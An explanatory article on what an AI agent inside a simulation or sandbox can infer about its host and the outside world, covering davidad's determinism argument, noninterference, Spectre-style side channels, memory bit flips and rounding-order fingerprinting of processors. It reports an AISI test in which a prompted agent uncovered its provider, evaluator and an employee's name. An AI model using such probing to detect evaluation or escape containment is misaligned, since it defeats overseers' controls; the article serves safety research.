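# What an agent inside a simulated environment can infer about its host hardware and the outside world

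## The agent, the simulation, the machine and the world outside

A simulated environment is a program that computes a world for an AI system, called the agent, to act in. The agent chooses an action, and the program works out what happens next and sends the agent a set of observations. Robotics researchers use such environments because falls in simulation don't damage robots and simulated data costs little to produce. AI testers use them to see what a system would do before they let it act in the real world.

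The agent receives only what the program returns. But the program runs on a physical computer, and people wrote the program and own the computer, so what it returns could in principle reveal facts about the machine and those people. How much it reveals is partly a question for computer security, which has studied leaks between programs since the early 1970s, and also for AI safety, where researchers want to know whether a confined system could learn enough about its surroundings to cause trouble in them.

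### One robot and what surrounds it

Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025), in *MuJoCo Playground*, describe a free software package for training robot controllers in simulation and then loading them onto real robots. One of the robots is the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged machine with three motorised joints in each leg. Suppose that a researcher trains a controller for the Go1 on one rented A100, a data-centre graphics processor made by Nvidia. (A graphics processor, or GPU, does a great many simple calculations at once, which suits both physics simulation and the training of neural networks.)

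The agent in this example is the controller, a small neural network that roboticists call a policy. It acts in a simulated environment, which consists of a physics engine, a virtual floor, and code that scores how well the robot walks. The researcher may also run all of this inside a sandbox, a set of restrictions that separates a running program from the rest of the machine and the network. The host is the machine that runs the simulation, including the GPU, the ordinary processor beside it, the memory and the system software. The operators are the researcher and the staff of the cloud company. "Outside world" means everything real beyond the simulation, including the host, the operators, the building, other people, chemistry and the current year.

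For walking tasks, the agent's policy receives only the direction of gravity relative to the body, the body's linear and angular velocity, the positions and velocities of the joints, its previous action, and the user's command for speed and turning. For a body with twelve joints, that makes 48 numbers. The policy outputs twelve numbers, one target position per joint.

Zakka, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe how *mjlab*, a newer framework of the same type, produces the list. At each step the program takes the action, advances the physics in several small increments, checks whether the episode should end, computes the reward, resets any robot that has fallen, issues new commands, applies disturbances such as a push, and then computes the next observation. Before the observation reaches the policy, the program can clip the raw values, rescale them, add noise, delay them, and attach a history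 of earlier ones. It counts the delay in control steps. The policy operates in simulated time, which the program counts, and has no access to host time, which passes for the physical machine. A step that takes the GPU a millisecond therefore looks the same to the policy as one that takes a minute.

Simulated time and host time can differ greatly. On a single A100, training on the Go1's flat-ground task ran at about 417,000 steps per second. If each step represents a fiftieth of a second, matching the finished controller's 50 steps per second on the real robot, one second of host time covers about 2.3 hours of robot time, divided among many copies of the robot. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) reports tests with up to 8,192 simulated humanoids in parallel on one consumer graphics card. No copy's observations include the others, though all of them compete for the same hardware.

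### Three kinds of agent

Arguments about what "an AI in a simulation" could learn often go wrong because the people arguing have different agents in mind. The Go1 policy, which controls a robot dog, is the most restricted. It cannot read a clock, open a file or choose a calculation for the host to run, although its leg movements do change what the physics engine computes. Its network carries nothing over from one step to the next except what returns to it as an observation. Training adjusts the network over millions of steps, so a regularity in the observations could influence it, but training favours whatever earns reward, and information about the GPU does not help the policy make the robot walk.

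An agent that can write and run its own programs can investigate its host in more ways. It can add up the same numbers in two orders and compare the totals, time a calculation if it has anything that works as a clock, read configuration files, and query the operating system about the hardware. *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes a test of this by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Staff placed OpenClaw, an open-source coding agent, in one of AISI's sandboxes and prompted it to find out how and why they had deployed it. At first, the sandbox had no outside network access except through internal relays to language models. The agent identified the cloud provider, the specific hardware and the institute, inferred an employee's full name, and compiled a chronology of research themes from a list of over a thousand model names. Staff tightened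 the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to get the same facts.

The experiment tested one agent on one platform, and that agent had instructions to look. It is good evidence of what such an agent can find, but it doesn't show much about how often one would look without being told to. The results don't apply to the Go1 policy, which cannot perform any of those checks.

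A language model trained on human text differs from both in what it knows before it observes anything. Even if it has no tools and can measure nothing, it can draw on what it has read about processors, cloud companies, AI laboratories and the tests they run. It already knows that an outside world exists, but it still has to work out which part of that world it is in. This kind of knowledge is usually called situational awareness. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) breaks it down into knowledge of what the system itself is, recognition of its circumstances (such as whether it is in a test or in real use), and the ability to act on both. One simple probe is an instruction to answer in German if the model is an AI and in English otherwise. A model could pass merely because its developers trained it to describe itself as an AI, so passing is weak evidence of situational awareness. *AwarenessBench*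 (2026) includes a harder task, in which the model must judge whether it is in deployment, in fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) or under evaluation.

The last two kinds are often combined. OpenClaw uses a language model to make decisions, and according to AISI it concluded that it was being evaluated partly from its setup and partly from its prior knowledge of the institute's work.

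### Evidence, counted in bits

Inference, as the word is used here, means updating on evidence. One starts with a set of hypotheses and a probability for each, and every observation shifts probability towards the hypotheses that made it likely. For two hypotheses A and B the rule is short:

odds of A against B afterwards = odds before × (chance of the observation if A ÷ chance of the observation if B)

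Suppose processors A and B are initially equally likely to be the host, and a certain rounded result turns up 90% of the time on A and 30% on B. Seeing that result once moves the odds of A to B from 1:1 to 3:1, a 75% probability for A.

A bit is the amount of information that cuts the possibilities in half. If the host has one of eight equally likely processor types, learning which one gives 3 bits, since three halvings take eight down to one (log₂ 8 = 3). A result that always occurs on two of the eight types and never on the others gives 2 bits, leaving one more to find. Independent observations add up, so many weak clues can amount to strong evidence. Ten independent results that each favor a hypothesis by 3 to 1 together favor it by about 59,000 to 1.

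A large observation may contain no evidence on a given question. If each of the Go1's 48 numbers takes up 32 bits of memory, the policy receives 1,536 bits at every step. If those numbers have the same probabilities whichever processor computed them, they carry zero bits of information about the processor, however many steps go by. This is the core of the argument that a fully deterministic simulation, one that gives the same result on every run, leaks nothing while it runs.

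The number of bits also doesn't measure what an agent can do with the evidence. A walking policy can't use three bits that single out an A100, because it has no hypotheses about processors to update. A language model that identified the same chip could infer the manufacturer, the likely customers and the earliest year the run could have taken place.

Facts about the host, such as its processor type, number of cores and system software version, are distinct from facts about the outside world, such as who the operators are, what they want, how humans think and how viruses replicate. An agent cannot learn facts about the outside world from a GPU's arithmetic alone. It also needs background knowledge or data that someone has left accessible. The agent in AISI's sandbox had both. It inferred the cloud provider from hardware identifiers and version strings because it could already connect such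 strings with companies, and it got the employee's name from a username in the network settings, which has nothing to do with how the machine computes.

### Inward and outward channels

An inward channel is any path by which facts about the outside world reach the agent. An outward channel is any path by which the agent's behaviour affects the outside world. The Go1 policy's outward channels include the training curves the researcher looks at, the electricity the GPU draws and, eventually, a real robot that walks across grass under the policy's control.

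Computer security researchers studied the outward flow of information first. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, such as a tax calculator, on private data and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to its owner. Blocking access to forbidden files is not enough, because the program might write to a file that the owner can read later, or encode the data in the bill for its services, a copy of which goes to the owner. Restricting the form of the bill reduces that leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it takes more drastic measures. The program might even alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, so that another program on the same machine can decode the data from the changes in speed.

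Lampson sorted these paths into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for information transfer. For the last two, he proposed letting the customer dictate what goes into them, if necessary by slowing the program to a fixed pace. A less demanding option was to accept some leakage and cap its rate. Two of his remarks matter just as much for a simulated agent. He noted that suitable coding can get a message reliably through a noisy channel, however small the effect on the system, as long as the effect is not zero. He also doubted that there was any rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

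The system-load example also works in reverse. If the confined program can detect changes in speed, the machine's other activity becomes an inward channel. Security researchers now use the more general term "side channel" for a path by which information passes through a by-product of computation, such as how long it takes. Writers on AI have also imagined more ambitious agents learning about the world outside. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story "That Alien Message", a civilisation inside a simulation works out a great deal about its makers from very little data.

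An agent that looks for signs of its host faces Lampson's problem in reverse, and the difficulty is different. Lampson's leaking program has an accomplice outside who knows the code and is waiting for the message. The agent has no accomplice and must recognise a pattern that nobody designed for it to read. But the host is not deliberately concealed, and most engineers who build robot simulators have never had a reason to conceal the processor.

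### Why computers round

Much of what an agent could learn about its host is in the last digits of ordinary arithmetic results. Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, as a fixed number of digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. In the classic 1991 tutorial *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Goldberg noted that almost every programming language has a floating-point type and that machines from PCs to supercomputers have special hardware for it. According to *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023), the common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits, the 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits, and bfloat16, which is popular for neural networks, keeps only 8. The exact sum or product of two such numbers usually needs more digits than the format has, so the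 machine rounds it.

When a machine rounds after each addition, the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 is 100.8, which rounds to 101. The machine is working correctly in both cases. A GPU that splits a long list of numbers among its cores must add them in some order, called the accumulation order, which may differ on another GPU.

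Since 1985, the IEEE 754 standard has limited how much floating-point arithmetic differs between machines. It requires each basic operation to return the exact result, rounded once, so two compliant machines that use the same format and rounding rule get the same result for any single addition. They can still get different results for a long sum. Arithmetic varies more among the specialised machine-learning cores in recent chips. Boldo and colleagues report that it often lacks clear documentation, and that researchers have to work out how these cores behave by feeding them carefully designed numbers and studying the results. An agent that can run its own programs could run similar tests.

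## What an agent can learn when the simulation is fully deterministic

Such tests work only because different machines return different digits. If every machine returned the same digits, an agent could not learn which processor had done the addition, however many numbers it added. A safety researcher who writes as davidad generalized this argument in a short post on 12 December 2022.

In *Side-channels*, davidad (2022) argues that an attacker inside a computation can learn about the outside world only from the computation's inputs. He accepts the common security advice that side channels are inevitable for information leaking out of a computer. An eavesdropper in the same room can use instruments such as an accurate clock, a sensitive microphone or a magnetic sensor, and even a distant one can observe the timing of any outputs it receives. An attacker inside the computation has no such instruments.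 It is part of a mathematical function, which has the same value whether an A100, a ten-year-old laptop or a person with a pencil works it out.

The argument depends on two precautions, and he doubted that AI laboratories took either by default. One is to give the agent only training data that would be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like minds had built the AI and atoms obeyed the Bohr model, which physicists have since replaced. Self-play in Go meets this standard because the rules of Go contain no chemistry. His example of a riskier but more useful source is a simulator of Newtonian physics with randomly shaped objects. CommonCrawl, a huge collection of web pages, does not meet the standard at all. The Go1 policy falls in between because the proportions of a commercial robot's legs are facts about the outside world.

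The other precaution is a strict sandbox with error-correcting memory and no clock, network, randomness, or anything else that varies from run to run. Both precautions limit only the information that reaches the agent. The agent still produces outputs, and davidad points out that if those outputs reach human minds, their effects could be hard to avoid or even notice.

### Observations as a function

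Three rules are enough to describe a deterministic simulation. Let x be the complete state of the simulated world, a the agent's action, o its observation, and s the seed, the number from which the program generates all its apparently random events.

x₀ = start(s)

xₜ₊₁ = step(xₜ, aₜ)

oₜ = show(xₜ)

Substituting each state into the next removes the states altogether. For a given program P, every observation is then a function of the seed and the actions so far:

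oₜ = f_P(s, a₀, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

The host does not appear on the right-hand side. Take two possible hosts, A and B, that both run P correctly. Given the same seed and actions, they produce the same observation with certainty. The ratio in the rule for updating odds is therefore 1 ÷ 1, and the odds of A against B stay where they were. In the notation of information theory, where H is the host and O the whole series of observations,

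I(H; O | P, s, a) = 0

Anyone who already knows the program, the seed and the actions learns nothing about the host from the observations, however long the run lasts.

An agent usually doesn't know the program or the seed, but it can infer parts of them from what it observes. The program and seed may be correlated with the host, since people tend to write programs that suit the machines they own. Observations can therefore contain some information about the host, but never more than the program and seed together contain. Suppose there are eight equally likely types of host, and programmers use one design for four of them and another design for the rest. An agent that identifies the design gains one bit of information about the host, which narrows the possibilities from eight types to four. It can't narrow them further, however long the simulation runs.

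This holds only if the deterministic computation includes the agent. The Go1 policy runs on the same GPU as the physics, and if its arithmetic came out differently on another GPU, its actions could differ too, even in a deterministic environment. The seed must also contain no information about the outside world. Programmers often take it from the system clock, so an agent that managed to reconstruct the seed would know when its run began.

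For davidad's argument to hold, "correctly" must also mean with identical results on every host where the agent might be, not just repeatable results on one machine. GPUs can add the numbers in a list in different orders, so two GPUs may return slightly different totals for the same list, even if each repeats its own total on every run. Both would pass the usual test for determinism, which repeats a run on the same machine, but the agent could still tell them apart by the total.

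### Noninterference

Computer scientists had formalised this stronger requirement forty years earlier, with human users in mind. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) wanted a precise way to state that what one group does on a shared computer has no effect on what another group sees. SRI, the research institute where they worked, says their theory became a formal basis for military systems that hold information at several levels of secrecy.

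Their model is a machine with users, commands, internal states and outputs. A history w is a list of who gave which command, in order. Let out_u(w) be what user u sees after that history, and let purge_G(w) be the same list without any of the commands from a group G. The group G does not interfere with u if, for every possible history w,

out_u(w) = out_u(purge_G(w))

In one example, a group's commands to create, change or delete a certain file do not interfere with u. If the file did not exist at the start, the system will always report to u that it does not exist, whatever the group has done since.

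In a simulation, u is the agent and G is everything on the host's side, including other customers' programs, the operators and the system clock. Suppose the agent steps forward, another customer's job fills half the memory, the agent turns left, and the GPU slows down because it is hot. The purged history contains only the step and the turn. Noninterference requires the agent's observations to be identical under the full and purged histories. This must hold for every possible history, so testing can expose a violation but can't rule one out.

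Goguen and Meseguer's theory of noninterference does not cover inference, where someone works out forbidden facts from permitted ones, or faulty hardware. Both matter for a simulated agent, because it is free to study its own world and draw conclusions about whoever made it, and because memory chips do fail. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean concluded that noninterference and its extensions can handle causes properly only if they treat the program itself as an explicit input to the system. In a simulation, the program is the input that contains its makers' decisions.

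### Clues in the program itself

Those decisions leave design clues, which are the same wherever the program runs, whereas runtime clues depend on the machine. An engineer can test a clue by repeating the run on other machines with the same seed and actions. If the clue changes, it is a runtime clue, but some runtime clues may stay the same. Full determinism of the kind davidad wants eliminates runtime clues but not design clues.

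A commenter on the post objected that complicated code can reveal the processor even if it is deterministic, and gave integer overflow as an example. In many languages, adding 1 to 2,147,483,647, the largest signed integer that fits in 32 bits, gives −2,147,483,648. An agent that saw a counter in its world jump like this could infer that the program stores the counter in 32 bits. The commenter took it as a sign of a 32-bit machine, but 64-bit processors also routinely run programs with 32-bit counters.

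The same commenter's other example was a function that splits a long list among eight cores, adds up each part and combines the results. The rounding errors depend on how the list is split. If the programmer prescribed eight parts, every machine gets the same total, and the agent learns about the programmer. But if the software counts the available cores and splits the list to match, the total depends on the host and noninterference fails. An agent that can test for the order in which the numbers were added could detect this.

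davidad argued in reply that one can infer less about a computer's makers from its number formats than one might think, because binary is a natural way to represent information and floating point is an obvious way to cover a wide range of sizes. He would worry slightly more if computers still used ten-digit decimal words, as the early ENIAC did, but every human manufacturer moved to binary, which suggests that non-human ones would too. The commenters pressed him on smaller details of the floating-point standard, such as subnormals, which are numbers so close to zero that the format stores them with fewer digits. He guessed that at least 10% of alien computers would have them. By that guess, the presence of subnormals gives at most 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) of information about which civilisation built the machine.

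davidad was more concerned about NaN payloads. A computer returns NaN, or "not a number", for a meaningless operation such as zero divided by zero, and manufacturers fill in its spare bits differently. He would filter out these runtime clues. The commenter replied that small choices add up, with a few bits of information from the length of the number, a few from the exponent, one from the existence of a negative zero, and so on. Nobody knows how many such bits an agent would need.

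How informative these clues are depends on which hypotheses the agent is comparing. The details of a number format might narrow things down considerably if the computer could come from any conceivable civilisation, but they narrow down very little among computers on Earth today, because nearly all of them follow the same standard. For example, an agent that discovers a negative zero in its world learns almost nothing about whether it is running on an A100 or a newer GPU.

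An agent could also ask what sort of world would run such a program. In davidad's picture, many places in a multiverse compute the same function, and the agent can only narrow them down from its inputs, starting from a Solomonoff-style prior, which gives simpler explanations a higher probability. The malign-prior argument also starts from this picture, and adds that beings in one of those places might try to exploit the agent's guesses. A language model could be much more specific. If it found itself controlling a four-legged body on a flat floor, it would probably recognise a robotics exercise, because it has read about them. Determinism doesn't remove that knowledge, which came with the model's trained weights, an input to the computation like any other. It only prevents the run from adding facts about the host.

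### A lower limit on the host's power

Even if the program contained no revealing choices, davidad allows that the agent could still learn that if it is in a simulation, the simulator has at least enough computing power to run it.

The agent could try to raise this limit by setting the host a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. If a computer inside the simulated world returns the factors, the agent can multiply them to confirm the answer, and may then conclude that the host did at least as much work as factoring requires. It would still know nothing about the host's speed, because it couldn't tell from simulated time how long the calculation took.

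In a footnote, davidad doubts that even this conclusion is secure. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and mathematicians have struggled to prove the same of most problems used in cryptography, so the host might know a shortcut. For example, the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to a billion in a few operations, instead of almost a billion additions. Compilers, the programs that translate code for the machine, can sometimes make such replacements automatically, and davidad points out that no one can say how good the simulators' compilers might be at this.

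The host's memory is no easier to measure. An agent that fills its world with random-looking data and later reads it all back can't conclude that the host stored it. In a deterministic simulation, all of that data follows from the program, the seed and the agent's actions, so the host could have discarded it and recomputed it when needed.

The simulators could also cheat if they choose the number that the agent wants to factor. They can make it by multiplying two primes they already know, then return those primes without any search. A program could fake results in many other ways, and davidad says he isn't confident either way about how much an agent could learn about the host's resources. The question hardly matters to the designer of a robot simulator, because an agent can't infer anything about the operators, their intentions or the building they work in from a lower limit on computing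 power.

### Spectre and the need for a clock

The sharpest dispute in the comments was about whether real processors behave like mathematical functions. v redex wrote that modern processors "leak information like a sieve". davidad answered that those leaks carry information out of the sandbox. v redex then cited Spectre, a family of processor flaws disclosed in 2018, which can let a sandboxed program read data from outside its sandbox.

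Spectre exploits the way processors save time by guessing which of two ways a program will continue and starting that work early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the abandoned work leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Data in the cache is quicker to read, so a program can time its reads to infer the contents of memory that it has no permission to read. JavaScript on a web page could infer the contents of its browser's memory this way, which makes Spectre an inward channel.

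According to davidad, a program has to measure something to learn about its surroundings. He argued that web pages can exploit Spectre only because browsers give them nondeterministic tools, such as precise timers, memory shared between running tasks, and messages whose order of arrival can vary. He proposed a modified version of WebAssembly, a compact instruction format that browsers can run, with a fixed form for every NaN and none of these tools. He was confident that reading the surroundings would be "robustly impossible" in that setting. The processor would still leave traces in its cache, but they would not affect any value the program can compute.

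A commenter called this reasoning a bit circular. An agent needs some nondeterminism to read outside facts, so a sandbox without any is safe by definition, and the open question is whether anyone can build one on a flawed processor. The commenter agreed that removing clocks and similar tools would greatly reduce the danger, since most known processor side channels need timing information. But one overlooked source of nondeterminism might serve as a crude clock, which would make every Spectre-type flaw usable again. The commenter suggested a known weakness of memory chips, in which certain patterns of heavy use can flip a nearby bit. If the rate of use affects when the bit flips, the flip might indicate how much time has passed. The commenter did not claim that this would work, only that something similar might.

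The complaint of circularity is partly fair, because the mathematics shows what follows if the host computes the function correctly, but not that the host does so. As evidence that it does, davidad relied on experience with blockchains, shared ledgers in which many separately owned computers run the same small programs, called smart contracts, and must agree on the results. He wrote that adapting a WebAssembly system for blockchains had been straightforward. This is good evidence for code of that type, because if a contract's result depended on one machine's cache, the computers would disagree and their owners would have a strong reason to find out why.

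Training a large neural network involves thousands of processors that work at once and finish their parts at unpredictable times, so commenters doubted that it could be deterministic. davidad thinks it can be, with little loss of speed, if engineers control the order in which the processors combine their results. He added that popular tools for isolating programs, such as Docker and Xen, do not provide determinism by default.

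### When memory makes a mistake

A host can also break determinism by accident. Another commenter noted that cosmic rays cause bit errors and that software can already detect them. Error correction makes these errors rarer but doesn't eliminate them. The commenter also listed processor bugs, heat-related errors and the charge levels in memory chips, which people have exploited in real applications.

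In response, davidad quoted a range of 0.2 to 20 faults per billion device-hours from a US government study, and estimated that training the language model GPT-3 had taken 1 to 3 million device-hours. The expected number of faults is the rate times the duration:

lowest: 0.2 ÷ 1,000,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 0.0002

highest: 20 ÷ 1,000,000,000 × 3,000,000 = 0.06

Even at the upper end, a run would have only about a 6% chance of a single fault. He concluded that an attacker inside the run would probably get zero bits this way.

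The calculation seems to mix up two meanings of "device". His upper figure matches one in *Memory Errors in Modern Systems* (Sridharan, DeBardeleben and colleagues, 2015), which analysed failures on two American supercomputers, Cielo and Hopper. The paper found that a common type of error correction could miss up to 20 errors per billion hours for each memory chip. The GPT-3 estimate presumably counts hours for a whole processor, which uses many memory chips. In a slide presentation of the same work, Sridharan and colleagues counted 1,144,832 chips in Cielo's 8,944 nodes (its individual computers), or 128 per node. They also showed that at 35 failures per billion hours for each chip, a machine of that size has a failure about once a day.

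If each device in the GPT-3 run had as many memory chips as a Cielo node, the expected number of faults would be 128 times higher, between 0.03 and 7.7. GPUs arrange their memory differently, so this estimate only gives a sense of scale. Still, it weakens the claim that a large training run will probably see no such errors, and current runs are much larger than GPT-3's.

Most memory errors never reach the program. *Understanding Memory Failures on a Petascale Arm System* (Ferreira, Levy and colleagues, 2022) reports about 4.37 million corrected errors in eight months on Astra, a supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories, or roughly six per node per day. An earlier study by the same group, *Understanding the Effects of DRAM Correctable Error Logging at Scale*, describes corrected errors as "essentially invisible" to the program, apart from a delay while the machine records them. An agent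 without a clock can't notice that delay. When the hardware detects an error it can't correct, the program usually has to restart from a saved state. The remaining errors are silent ones, which the hardware misses and which put a wrong value into the computation.

The distinction explains why published rates differ so much. *DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber, 2009) reports 25,000 to 70,000 errors per billion device-hours per megabit of memory in a large fleet of servers. But one damaged cell can cause errors repeatedly, and on Astra a single fault produced more than 91,000 errors. Neither number is an estimate of how many wrong values a program would receive.

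Even if a silent error reaches the agent, the agent can recognise it only if it knows the correct value, for instance because it did the same calculation twice and got two answers. The Go1 policy cannot do this, and would respond to a wrong joint angle as it does to sensor noise. A more capable agent could conclude that its hardware is fallible, but a language model would already have assumed this.

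An agent can infer little else from a flip, because the events that cause flips have almost nothing to do with the facts it might want. Altitude is about the best exception, since more cosmic radiation reaches high ground. Sridharan and colleagues compared Cielo, at 7,320 feet in Los Alamos, with Hopper, near sea level in Oakland. The fault rate on Cielo was 2.9 times as high for one manufacturer's chips, but slightly lower for another's. If an agent knew that it had the first manufacturer's chips, knew these rates, and considered the two sites equally likely, one flip in a run where flips are rare would raise the probability of Los Alamos from 50% to about 74%. With the other manufacturer's chips, the same flip would make Oakland slightly more likely.

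Engineers with full access to a machine struggle to interpret such patterns. On Astra, Ferreira and colleagues had months of incomplete error logs and temperature readings from the nodes every minute. Neither temperature nor cosmic rays could adequately explain why some parts of a rack had more errors than others. An agent with one or two flips and no map of the machine would have far less to go on. Thinking harder wouldn't help, since the flips carry no information about viruses, human psychology or the operators' plans.

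The commenter who raised memory errors largely accepted that they carry little information, but worried that a rare error might expose a bug, which might then open a much wider inward channel. A bit flip in the wrong place could in principle damage the sandbox itself, although an agent that can't choose where random flips land would have to be very lucky to cause this. Davidad agreed that no hardware is perfect and recommended strong error correction for any advanced AI, mainly because errors are bad in general. He said he would "bet the farm" that a task-specific AI could not learn any virology through side channels if the laboratory made a decent effort to keep its computation deterministic.

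## How rounding errors identify the processor and its software

That effort matters, because ordinary numerical software does not return the same digits on every machine. The programmers of numerical libraries usually choose whichever order of addition runs fastest on each chip, and they rarely document it. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing Floating-Point Accumulation Orders in Software/Hardware Implementations*, illustrate the consequence with three numbers in half precision, a 16-bit format that keeps 11 binary digits:

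(0.5 + 512) + 512.5 = 1025

0.5 + (512 + 512.5) = 1024

In this format, neighbouring numbers are 0.5 apart between 512 and 1,024, and 1 apart between 1,024 and 2,048. The first calculation needs no rounding, since 0.5 + 512 is exactly 512.5, and adding the other 512.5 gives exactly 1025. In the second, 512 + 512.5 is 1024.5, which is halfway between two available numbers, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 1024. Adding the remaining 0.5 gives 1024.5 again, which also rounds to 1024.

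A program that gets a total of 1024 can infer that the machine added the two large numbers first. A total of 1025 leaves two possible orders, because adding 0.5 to either large number first gives 1025. Longer sums have far more possible orders, so a tester needs numbers whose totals distinguish between more of them.

### How FPRev reconstructs the order

Xie and colleagues built a tool called FPRev that finds the complete order in which a machine adds numbers from the totals alone, without the source code or a clock. The tester fills a list with ones and replaces two of them with M and −M, where M is so large that adding ones to it leaves it unchanged. For 32-bit numbers, they use 2¹²⁷. Any 1 that the machine adds to M or −M before the two cancel is lost to rounding. The total therefore equals the number of ones that join the sum after M and −M cancel.

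The computed sum of the list (M, 1, −M, 1) depends on the order of addition when M is so large that adding 1 to either M or −M leaves it unchanged after rounding. A machine that adds from left to right gets M, then 0, then 1. A machine that adds in pairs gets M from the first pair and −M from the second, so its total is 0.

One placement can't settle the order, so FPRev moves M and −M around. With four numbers there are six placements:

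| Positions of M and −M | Total, left to right | Total, in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 2 |

Subtracting a total from the length of the list gives the size of the group that the machine had combined when M and −M cancelled. In the right-hand column, placing M and −M in positions 1 and 2, or in positions 3 and 4, gives 4 − 2 = 2, and every other placement gives 4. The machine must have added the first two numbers, separately added the last two, and then combined the results. The middle column gives groups of two, three and four, so the machine added each new number to a running total. Xie and colleagues draw the order of additions as a summation tree, in which the listed numbers are the leaves and each addition joins two branches.

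Trying every possible order until one reproduces the machine's totals is much slower than using FPRev. There are 9,694,845 ways to bracket just 16 numbers in a fixed sequence, and Xie and colleagues found that such a search could take over 24 hours. FPRev took less than a hundredth of a second. Its full version skips placements whose results follow from earlier ones, and it handled 8,192 numbers in about a second, so running time would not stop an agent that can run a short Python program.

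FPRev assumes that the order of additions is fixed. If a program adds numbers in whatever order its parallel tasks finish, there is no single tree to find. Xie and colleagues did not come across any popular library that adds this way.

### Which processors agree

The researchers tried the tool on three server processors with NumPy, a popular Python library for numerical work. NumPy's sum function added numbers in the same order on all three. It adds fewer than eight numbers from left to right, and for 8 to 128 numbers it keeps eight interleaved running totals and then combines them in pairs. An agent that tested only this function could learn that it was probably using NumPy, but not which of the three processors it was running on.

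Matrix operations did differ between processors. When NumPy multiplied an 8×8 matrix by a vector, an Intel Xeon E5-2690 v4 and an AMD EPYC 7V13 both kept two interleaved totals for each row, while an Intel Xeon Silver 4210 added from left to right. The test therefore distinguished the two Intel chips from each other but not the E5-2690 v4 from the AMD chip. The Silver 4210 machine had 40 virtual cores and the other two had 24 each, so the order of addition may depend more on the size of the machine than on its manufacturer. If these three processors were the only candidates and equally likely, adding from left to right would identify the Silver 4210 and give 1.6 bits of information, while the other order would leave two candidates and give only 0.6 bits.

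GPUs showed the same pattern. The sum function in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, added numbers in the same order on Nvidia's V100, A100 and H100. But PyTorch's half-precision matrix multiplication produced a different summation tree on each, with five branches at every junction on the V100, nine on the A100 and 17 on the H100.

### Inside the matrix units

Those extra branches come from tensor cores, the specialised circuits that multiply matrices on recent Nvidia GPUs. A tensor core adds several products to a running total in one step. It first aligns all the numbers and cuts off the digits that are too small to keep, so the order in which it then adds them doesn't affect the result. A V100 adds four products at a time, an A100 eight and an H100 16. Counting the running total, that makes five, nine and 17 branches.

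Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, worked out this arithmetic in detail for eleven Nvidia GPUs. They began with numbers designed to expose one feature at a time, such as how many digits the unit keeps, and wrote a software model to match. Then they ran the model and the real chip on sets of up to 100 million random inputs, studied every mismatch and corrected the model, until no mismatches remained. Their results sort ten of the GPUs into five groups:

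| GPUs | Products per step, 16-bit inputs | Binary places kept, 16-bit inputs | Products per step, 8-bit inputs | Binary places kept, 8-bit inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 | no 8-bit format | no 8-bit format |
| A100, A2, A30 | 8 | 24 | no 8-bit format | no 8-bit format |
| L40S, RTX 1000 Ada | 8 | 24 | 16 | 13 |
| H100, H200 | 16 | 25 | 32 | 13 |
| B200, RTX PRO 6000 | 16 | 25 | 32 | 25 |

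If the ten GPUs were equally likely, identifying the exact one would take 3.3 bits of information. Tests with 16-bit inputs can only sort them into groups of one, five and four, which gives 1.4 bits on average. Tests with 8-bit inputs raise that to 2.2 bits. More tests of this kind would not distinguish an H100 from an H200, because their matrix units do the same arithmetic.

Whether an agent can tell two chips apart also depends on which instruction it uses. On an H100, one instruction uses the 8-bit circuits directly, while another first converts the inputs to 16 bits. Khattak and Mikaitis found that the B200 also converts the inputs for the second instruction, so an agent that used only that instruction would get matching results from the two chips.

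A V100's tensor core can give different sums for the same numbers, depending on which multiplication produced them. Suppose it adds 2.25 and two copies of 2⁻²³. The result is 2.25 + 2⁻²² if the 2.25 came from 1.5 × 1.5, but only 2.25 if it came from 1 × 2.25. The tensor core leaves the product of 1.5 × 1.5 as 10.01 in binary instead of shifting it to the standard 1.001 × 2, so there is room for one more digit at the small end.

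Published models of a processor's arithmetic can be wrong. When Khattak and Mikaitis simulated one earlier model of the V100, its results differed from the real chip's on 55% of random inputs. Their own models also needed a correction after a user reported mismatches on GitHub. An agent that used that earlier model as its reference could easily have ruled out the V100 while running on one.

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) studies the same units so that auditors can check AI companies' work. An auditor would repeat a GPU computation on an ordinary processor, reproducing its arithmetic exactly, and any difference in the digits would point to cheating or a mistake. The paper's tests look for groups of products that can cancel out without affecting the rest of the sum. On the A100's generation of chips, the running total and the first eight products form such a group. The H100's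 generation adds all 16 products at once. Both findings agree with FPRev's trees. Hawkeye's software then reproduced 100,000 random products of 16×16 matrices with every bit correct.

### Identifying a machine from a model's answers

These tests all feed chosen numbers straight into a sum or a matrix multiplication. Customers of a language-model company can't do that, but they may want to know whether it uses the expensive GPUs it advertises. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the GPU and its software from a model's answers alone.

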